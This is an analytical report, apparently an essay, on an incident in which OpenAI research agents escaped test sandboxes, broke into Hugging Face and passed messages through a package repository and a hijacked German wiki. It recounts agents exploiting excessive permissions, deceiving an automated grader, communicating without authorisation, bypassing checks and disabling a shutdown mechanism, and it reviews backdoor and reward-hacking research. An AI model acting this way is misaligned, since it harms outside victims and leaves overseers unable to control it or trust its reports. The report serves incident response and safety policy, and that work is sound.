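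Many agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, which gives some evidence for this. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, even though the remaining agents still had access. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the loss of those agents and partly to the lack of useful results.

An operator in this position can disconnect the servers that run the model instead of tracking down each machine an agent has touched. The operator still has to revoke credentials and clean up what the agents left behind, but can do so while no agent is working against it.

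This advantage disappears if a person or an agent copies the weights to a machine the operator doesn't control. The operator can shut down every copy it knows about, but the stolen one will keep running and can create others. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They consider ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient.

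A company that runs an openly released model can isolate its own copies, but the weights are public from the start, so the developer can't isolate the copies that other people run. The developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Stopping every copy would require help from computing providers or governments, and some copies would probably keep running even then. OpenAI expects openly released models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

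## Removing the cause and returning to service

By the end of July, OpenAI had begun rebuilding its compromised servers and had shut down the family of models behind most of the attack. Eradication and recovery remained, and both depend on having a clean version to restore. OpenAI could rebuild its servers from clean software, but its models were much harder to fix.

### Why a model has no infected file

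Malicious software on a server sits in files that a trusted copy of the system doesn't contain. An administrator can remove it by wiping the disk and installing the trusted copy, then confirm the result by comparing file fingerprints with the vendor's.

A model's tendency to cheat comes from the same weights that produce its useful work, so there is no separate file to remove. Checking fingerprints doesn't help either. If OpenAI had restored its main research model from a backup, the fingerprint would have matched, but the restored model would have been the same one that attacked Hugging Face.

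### What training had rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. If a model gets the right result by a forbidden method and the grader doesn't notice, training makes the model more likely to use that method again.

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar cases. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could study only by sending test inputs and looking at the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer exactly and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. It explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time.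 Training also rewarded this kind of conduct.

The second task resembles the impossible tasks of July because the agent couldn't complete it by the intended means and had an overly broad permission it could use. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks but says it can't ensure that every task in a very large training run is solvable as intended.

OpenAI also found a change in unauthorised communication between agents during a training run that contributed to the main research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training, in which its models had learned to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that they carried the habit into tasks where the tool was switched off.

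These trends fit the idea that rewards strengthened the misconduct, but they don't prove it. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent might find more loose permissions even if it were no more inclined to look for them. Researchers could separate the two explanations with an ablation, in which they repeat the training without the rewarded examples and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such experiment, but it did find cases in which cheating earned a reward, so reinforcement is probably at least part of the explanation.

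### Earlier checkpoints and derived models

The first option is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. After a break-in, responders look for a backup from before the intruder arrived, but there is no equivalent date for a tendency that grows gradually during training. An earlier checkpoint would probably probe its surroundings less often, but somebody would have to decide what rate was low enough. Rolling back within the same run would do even less to reduce unauthorised communication, because only the serious kind had become more common during the run.

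Rolling back also discards anything useful the model learned after the checkpoint. If the developer then resumes training on the same tasks with the same graders, the misconduct will probably return. An earlier checkpoint is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for corrected training.

Models derived from a faulty checkpoint also need attention, because they start with its weights and may keep the fault through further training. A fault might also spread between models that share no weights, because developers often train one model on text that another has produced. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on internal models whose output is used to train others, and to filter machine-written training data more strictly. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the main research model would have influenced OpenAI's products through such training data, a question outside their agreed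 scope.

Ancestry alone doesn't show which models are faulty. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour) was different. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The cause could be a training method these models shared, or the test conditions, rather than a fault inherited from one model. It makes sense to stop derived models first, as OpenAI did, and then test each separately.

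### Whether more training removes the fault

Developers can also keep the model and train it further to behave better. The best-known reason for doubting that this works is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They deliberately trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger was present, which researchers call a backdoor. They then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training:

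- reinforcement learning from people's ratings of the model's answers
- supervised training on examples of good behaviour
- adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke misconduct and trains the model not to respond to them that way

According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal them better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that such behaviour can persist, and that adversarial training may make a model better at recognising its trigger instead of removing the behaviour.

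*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also argues that if training can't remove deception that researchers planted and know about, it must be even less likely to remove deception that emerges by itself. That doesn't follow. A backdoor is hard to train away partly because it stays inactive without its trigger, so ordinary training has little misconduct to correct. The July agents misbehaved without a secret trigger when their tasks were impossible, and a developer can recreate that condition in training. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour by training it on situations similar to their tests. But an emergent fault is harder to remove in another way, because nobody knows all the conditions in which it appears.

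*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a more direct way to remove backdoors. The method identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the backdoor and edits the weights to suppress it. After the edit, the model's activity looked the same with and without the trigger, while the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests remained. This is the closest thing so far to deleting an infected file. But the models were fairly small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A general habit of looking for shortcuts may not correspond to one removable pattern. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts.

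*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, found that behaviour planted in a small agent's earliest training could survive later training on clean data and almost never appear without its trigger. More training can therefore make misconduct rarer, but good test results afterwards don't show that the fault is gone.

### Restricting or retiring the model

An operator that can't correct the weights can restrict what the model can do, which is quick and doesn't require understanding the fault. One example is OpenAI's normal product setup, which greatly reduced infrastructure compromises in its preliminary tests. But the setup leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault can reappear whenever somebody runs the model without it, as OpenAI's testers had done in July. The setup also relies partly on instructions to stay within bounds, which a model may ignore. Limits on network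 connections and credentials don't depend on the model following instructions.

Retiring the model is the surest way to stop that model, but it makes the incident harder to explain. OpenAI encrypted the main research model and barred its researchers from using it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter saw no good reason to make that restriction permanent. The objection is reasonable, because researchers can't test an explanation of the model's conduct without running the model. Keeping one copy in an isolated environment for investigators would be better than deleting the model or returning it to general research. Retirement also doesn't correct the training, so a successor could acquire the same fault.

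OpenAI has combined these approaches. It stopped the main model, restricted other work and is changing how it trains future models. It plans to reward honesty about actions and failures, and to set thresholds for when staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. The thresholds seem especially useful because rolling back is much less disruptive if somebody notices the trend early.

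### When the fault lies outside the weights

Sometimes an agent misbehaves because of a false entry in its stored memory, an altered tool or a changed configuration file. The old recovery routine then works much better, because these can be replaced separately. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a response to an attack in which many agents carry a hidden instruction that is triggered later.

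Responders begin by revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outside connections, stopping the agents from synchronising with each other and making shared storage read-only. They can do this before they know where the hidden instruction is. Next they preserve logs stored outside the agents and record fingerprints of everything that shapes the agents' conduct, including weights, memory, tools and start-up instructions. If they compared only the weights, they could easily miss the fault.

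They then rebuild each part from a protected source that they know is good. They reinstall tools from fixed lists and reconstruct memories from records of where each entry came from, because restoring the whole memory database could bring the false entry back. They also have to prevent rebuilt agents from copying contaminated material from other agents. After replacing credentials and running limited trials, they return network and messaging access in steps. Matsuoka also wants at least one backup kept offline or under separate administration, because an attack may target the backups.

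This is a proposal, not an account of a real recovery, and it depends on operators having kept good records of what went into an agent's memory. Parts of it would have helped OpenAI deal with the leftover keys that agents reused on 19 July, but not with the models themselves.

Responders who don't know whether the fault is in the model or its memory could test each separately. In a sealed environment without working credentials, they could run the suspect model with an empty memory, and a different model with the suspect memory. If the different model misbehaves, they can clean the memory. If the suspect model still misbehaves, restoring files won't be enough. The misconduct may also appear only when the suspect model and memory are together, in which case responders should treat both as suspect.

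### What would justify a return to service

The obvious way to show that a repair worked is to recreate the incident and check that the model no longer misbehaves. When misconduct is rare, this takes a very large number of runs. If a model completes 1,000 independent runs without misconduct, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 150 of 50,000 agents would misbehave. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 50,000, the operator would need about 150,000 runs without misconduct.

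This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which it may not. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating models, mentions research in which Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. Repeating the same test doesn't correct either error. An operator can make tests more realistic and compare them with records of ordinary work, but the result will still be uncertain.

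OpenAI's conditions for resuming work depend more on the model's surroundings. The company decides on each workload separately, and each must have a restricted environment, network and prompt controls, monitoring and review. When OpenAI published its technical report in August, ExploitGym was still disabled internally, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests were not automatically cleared. The company also strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and expanded its monitoring before restarting training after a two-week pause, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

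This is much stricter than OpenAI's approach in early July. The technical report doesn't set a maximum rate of misconduct for a model, which is a gap. But the emphasis on surroundings is sensible, because engineers can check whether a firewall blocks a connection without worrying that it will behave differently when they aren't looking. The July sandboxes still failed, so the operator needs several independent barriers and should have people attack them before trusting them.

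OpenAI's new response protocol will also specify who approves restoration. Preferably, that person wouldn't be responsible for the delayed research. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that the company closest to the technical evidence may be badly placed to judge that evidence, because it faces commercial and reputational pressure to reach a conclusion quickly.

### Looking for the root cause

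Root-cause analysis identifies the conditions that produced an incident and which of them must change to prevent another. There are usually several conditions, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts into three types: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as instructions hidden in a document, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. The July incident had all three. Training had rewarded probing, the agents had impossible tasks and a shared repository, and they were wrong about what the scorer would check. Correcting any one of these might have changed the outcome, but not necessarily the agents' willingness to cheat elsewhere.

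*If we had a misalignment warning shot* shows how the remedy depends on the cause, using the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a simple rule requiring approval for deletions may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the rule.

The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

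Investigators can test explanations by changing one condition at a time. In another case, a check blocked the model Kimi K2 Thinking from submitting a small code change because the code already contained errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. Investigators predicted that if Kimi was avoiding work, it would bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. They then let Kimi choose a narrower review, which could have hidden the bypass, and found no sign that it chose one for that reason. They concluded that Kimi was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence that it knew its developers would disapprove. They warned that Kimi might have recognised the test.

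This method requires investigators to reproduce the incident. They need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and these may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. The July agents were using Hugging Face's systems and reading messages from hundreds of other agents, so an exact replay is probably impossible. Investigators could still recreate smaller parts, such as the moment an agent first finds the message board.

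### Who should investigate

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

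METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether the model would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, and ablations would also help. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Its own investigation of the July incident with Redwood was narrower, and did not cover root causes in training or OpenAI's planned fixes.

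Several people have compared this with how governments investigate air accidents. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted a neutral investigator with the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents.

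flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* objects to giving METR that status. (DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response.) It criticises the July investigation for accepting OpenAI's transcripts and its copy of the message board as OpenAI delivered them, whereas a forensic investigator would be expected to collect and preserve evidence. This is a good argument against treating METR's existing role as equivalent to the NTSB's. It also strengthens the case for an investigator with legal powers, because METR couldn't have demanded the evidence itself.

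The comparison has technical limits. Unlike a broken engine part, a model can respond differently from one run to the next, and it may behave differently under examination. Giving outsiders access to the weights also creates an opportunity to steal them. However, investigators can run a preserved model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft.

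Timing may be a bigger difficulty, since a developer could replace a model before a months-long investigation ends. The findings would still be useful if they concerned a task, grader or training method that the developer was using for the replacement.

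## Reporting when the victim is also responsible

Outsiders can't investigate an incident that a company keeps to itself. Incident response assumes victims will usually want to report, but many ordinary victims of cybercrime don't.

In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims worldwide. For about seven months, its agents could see whom the gang was attacking and give victims the keys to unlock their files. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Investigators could compare the reports with the gang's own records, whereas most estimates of under-reporting depend on what victims admit in surveys.

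Victims may understandably keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers, or because they would rather pay the ransom and move on. But their silence leaves the next victim without a warning. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the US government had historically relied on voluntary reports. That looked inadequate after Russian spies entered government networks through updates from the software supplier SolarWinds, and ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021. Congress responded in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

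More than four years later, the main duty in CIRCIA still isn't in force because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hasn't issued the detailed rule, which was legally due in October 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. The rule would give critical infrastructure organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The government hasn't released the final text, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so it is unclear which AI developers, if any, the rule will cover.

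CISA also revised its voluntary reporting form in November. The form has options for incidents involving malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An operator whose own agents had broken into its systems could tick "insider threat", but CISA would learn little from that about what had happened.

### What an operator has to lose

An operator has the usual reasons not to report an incident, and some additional ones. It may not know that it has anything to report. OpenAI couldn't have reported its role in the Hugging Face intrusion before 20 July, when its responders found the connection. Even when someone in the company knows, the people who decide what to disclose may not hear about it, as happened with the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May.

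The operator may also be liable for what its agents do to others. A hospital hit by ransomware may have to answer for poor security, but nobody accuses it of carrying out the attack. OpenAI may be blamed for what its own agents did. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written database entry, mentions an official investigation by Alabama. Anything OpenAI publishes could become evidence in such a case.

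Lawyers therefore tend to be closely involved. OpenAI calls outside counsel a key partner in its response and says it hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist counsel. Companies often hire investigators this way after ordinary breaches, partly because it can help keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. The practice is legally sensible, but it makes sharing lessons quickly harder.

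Disclosure can also reduce trust in the operator's main product. The British Library could describe its attack frankly without giving readers a reason to doubt its collection. An AI developer has to tell customers that a model it made, perhaps closely related to the one they use, broke into another company.

OpenAI's updates show some sensitivity to this. It began its 28 July update by saying that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, was already on sale. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that a relative of Astra, its next model, had taken part in the 19 July compromise. The relative was not intended for release, so the earlier statement was still accurate, but customers reading it in July could easily have thought that the problem was less closely connected to OpenAI's products than it was.

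### The disclosures of July and August

OpenAI's conduct in July is also the best evidence against being too pessimistic about whether a responsible victim will report. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI matched the stolen credentials on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. CIRCIA would allow three days for a private report to the government.

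Axios noted that OpenAI had disclosed the separate GitHub incident only a day earlier. The company was evidently willing to publish some embarrassing facts.

However, the first statement left out a good deal. It described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to their test and had escaped a highly isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). It didn't mention the alert of 27 June, the compromise that responders had found on 5 July, or the message board they had shut down the day before the statement.

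Other companies soon asked for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was continuing. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. The bullet points disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The message board and some of the earlier history became public at the Black Hat conference in early August, and the fullest account of the missed warnings followed on 26 August.

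A company shouldn't wait for a complete account before warning people, so an incomplete first statement is acceptable. But the news that agents were coordinating through a package repository took about two weeks to appear, and it was useful to every developer with a similar repository. OpenAI could have warned other developers privately in the meantime, and may have done so.

OpenAI's speed is also weaker evidence of openness than it appears, because its role would probably have come out anyway. Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's repository in its records and had involved the police. An incident in which no victim is looking for the culprit would be a better test.

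### The German wiki

In one such incident in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki about programming and used it for about two months to pass messages to each other, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it and published their evidence on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the case weeks earlier and kept it quiet (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

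Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is partly fair, because OpenAI's post of 26 August had used an invented example to describe agents leaving notes for one another in external systems. Researchers could learn about the general problem from that description. But the owner of an affected website couldn't learn from it that they needed to check for damage or remove thousands of messages.

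OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to set standards for when and how it shares misalignment incidents, and promised a framework. Meanwhile, Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups and reported that agents had used at least ten more sites for unauthorised communication. Many of the investigators had searched for strings that also appeared on the German wiki. This is ordinary indicator matching, and any website owner could have done it if OpenAI had published the strings.

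The two cases suggest that disclosure depends heavily on whether someone else is likely to find out. Anthropic is a more encouraging example because it found its incidents by searching its own records and published them, though no victim had traced the activity to it. It did so soon after OpenAI's disclosure, when every developer was facing questions about its own tests. One company's report can therefore prompt others to report, at least for a while.

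### What outside investigators could see

An outside investigation can check an operator's account, but OpenAI largely set the terms of the one by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI chose a period that left out the staff observations of late May and the compromise of 19 July. The agreement also excluded any assessment of how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The investigators could study what the agents had done, but not whether the company had responded properly or disclosed everything it should have.

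Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed publicly. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. This was a reasonable question, and the answer was yes. That answer could also shift some attention from the models to the test.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues generous access in some ways. It let them extend a planned two-day visit to six days, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. But they had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of collecting it themselves.

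OpenAI had no right to redact the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It did redact some context about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect intellectual property. That concern is valid because the details could help a rival. But they might also have helped explain the misconduct, so an investigator should be able to give them to a regulator even if the public never sees them.

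The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, their computing credit and any future invitation. They were open about these limits, and still reached different findings from OpenAI's on the agents' motives. But OpenAI could have ended the work by declining to provide more data.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. California's is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to SB 53. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds detail.

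| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with weights; some deception of the developer | Much the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
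| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
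| Internal models | Yes, if training used enough computing power | Probably yes, on a similar basis | Disputed |

California's law covers internal models most clearly. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

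Its definition of an incident is narrow, though, and breaking into another company isn't enough by itself to require a report. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The July agents hurt nobody, and there is no sign of damage on that scale. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so that exclusion might not apply. But the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that scorer counts as monitoring by the developer.

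The EU code fits the July case better because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the package repository compromise that responders found on 5 July had counted as such a breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

An earlier report might still have changed nothing. The AI Office would have had less than a day to understand it. The office would also have had no duty to warn Hugging Face, and nobody yet knew the company was a target. The Future Society, a policy organisation, observes that "reporting is not response", since the US has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

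All these deadlines also start when the operator learns of an incident or decides that it has had one, so a company with poor monitoring can comply while reporting few of its incidents. Shorter deadlines won't solve this unless the law also requires operators to monitor for incidents.

OpenAI has filed a report on the wiki case with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because investigators have shown no theft or measurable harm. This is another gap, because when agents escape their limits without hurting anyone, regulators can learn of the danger before it causes harm. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

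### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

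Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office then requested information about the incidents themselves, after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

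Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act doesn't specify what happens when a laboratory test reaches the real world by accident. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the July incident outside the Act's reporting rules.

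The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world.

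Küsters's reading of the text is the more natural one for the main research model, since OpenAI never meant to release it. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, although the copies in the tests ran without their usual filters. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

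Whatever the Commission decides, a reporting duty that depends on a model's commercial status suits these incidents poorly, because Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and leave ordinary research exempt.

### Staff who speak up

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company has something to report. California's law forbids developers from punishing staff with safety responsibilities who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally. The European Commission has created confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations of the AI Act, according to JURIST's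 *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

Such protection matters because companies can make speaking out expensive. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists exposed them.

The wiki case shows that information can get out informally, since the Reuters story relied partly on two people familiar with the matter. But whistleblowing would probably have done little in May or June. There is no public evidence that anybody at OpenAI tried to raise the alarm and was silenced. Staff saw the message board and did not realize it was important. Even a worried employee would have struggled to show that some notes in a package repository posed a danger to more than 50 people, which is roughly what California's protection for reports of danger requires. An employee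 who believes the company has broken the reporting law itself has an easier case to make.

### An information-sharing centre for AI

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC), where members could exchange warnings without waiting for public reports. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan set no deadline, and the center does not appear to have opened.

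Its stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. A bank could use it to learn about a new attack on AI systems. It is less clear whether it would also handle a developer's reports about the developer's own misbehaving model.

Legal protection is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported in November that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew it for another ten years. The law covers information such as software vulnerabilities and ways of defeating security controls. A developer could probably share information about a flaw in a package repository under it, but might be less sure that it covers evidence that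 the developer's own training had rewarded cheating.

A sceptic could also question whether there is anything useful to share. ISAC members exchange warnings because the same criminal may attack all of them, but only OpenAI ran the main research model, so a fingerprint of its weights would be useless to anyone else.

Much of the surrounding information would be useful, however:

- **Software flaws.** Other developers may use the same package repository, and their agents may find the same way out.
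- **Faulty tests.** If either Anthropic or Meta had warned the other about the open internet access in Irregular's tests, the other could have checked its own.
- **Impossible tasks.** OpenAI could tell other users of ExploitGym which tasks its models had never solved.
- **Traces on outside sites.** Text from the message boards and lists of misused accounts would help website owners search their own records.
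- **Training problems.** Developers could describe the kinds of task that rewarded unauthorised access, without revealing how they trained the whole model.

The last item is the most valuable for preventing misconduct, but it is the hardest to share because it comes closest to trade secrets. Members could send it to the centre's staff, who would combine reports from several companies before passing on a warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement among its members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, which an AI-ISAC could build on. A government-backed centre could include smaller developers, testing firms and likely victims such as Hugging Face.

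### Whether evidence would stop a developer

Reporting is useful only if somebody acts on the report. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that this would happen. In *Would Catching Your AIs Trying to Escape Convince AI Developers to Slow Down or Undeploy?*, he imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research. The company catches a model planting a backdoor or trying to copy its own weights out of the company.

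Shlegeris expected that people who weren't already worried about misalignment would find this unconvincing. A model that does many kinds of work will sometimes do strange things, so one bad act could look like a fluke. Other developers could decide that it had little to do with their own models. Stopping would be extremely expensive, particularly if competitors carried on. Developers might therefore keep using a model they had caught misbehaving, so it is important to plan for that.

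OpenAI's response after 20 July counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument. The company gave up the main model and accepted costly delays to its most advanced research. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it might need to pace the development of new capabilities so that safeguards stay ahead.

But the circumstances made these sacrifices easier than in Shlegeris's example. The model was a little-used prototype, and the intrusion had an outside victim and was already public. Investigators also had a huge record of misconduct by hundreds of agents, which nobody could dismiss as a single odd act. Before the victim came forward, OpenAI had twice found agents misusing its systems and continued testing. Its staff didn't understand how serious the evidence was, so this wasn't a deliberate decision to keep using a dangerous model, though the result for Hugging Face was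 the same as if it had been.

The reaction of other developers is harder to judge. Anthropic searched its records and found its own incidents, so it clearly didn't treat the July attack as irrelevant to its own models. But searching old transcripts is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model that customers or researchers depend on. The closest case to that choice in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI kept on sale with its usual safeguards.

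## Extending the security playbook to AI systems

After the July incident, OpenAI began adding to its existing AI incident response plan. The main addition is a protocol for misaligned models. It will list warning signs that staff must escalate, such as agents getting past a boundary or coordinating across separate runs without permission. It will also specify which teams take part and who may pause work, isolate systems and notify outsiders. OpenAI says agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, so a response may need alignment researchers as well as security staff.

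Many security specialists think AI systems call for better logs, some new containment steps and extra expertise, but not a new discipline.

### Familiar moves at a new speed

The specialists argue that any intruder, human or machine, needs a way in, working credentials and a route to the next system, and that defenders can block or detect it at each point. The July agents needed all three. SANS Internet Storm Center therefore concluded that AI changes the speed, scale and cost of attacks but is "not rewriting their physics". OpenAI similarly wrote in its August report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that limited access, separated systems and strong authentication remain vital.

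On this view, defenders mostly need to apply the old controls more strictly. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal, since agents may find the flaw in any one of them. It also recommends that defenders constantly test their defenses with their own attacking agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center wants companies to isolate AI test environments as strictly as those used to run live malware, and warns that blocking web access may leave other ways out. Earlier in 2026, the security company Check Point showed that a supporting service in ChatGPT's code sandbox could secretly carry data in both directions. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

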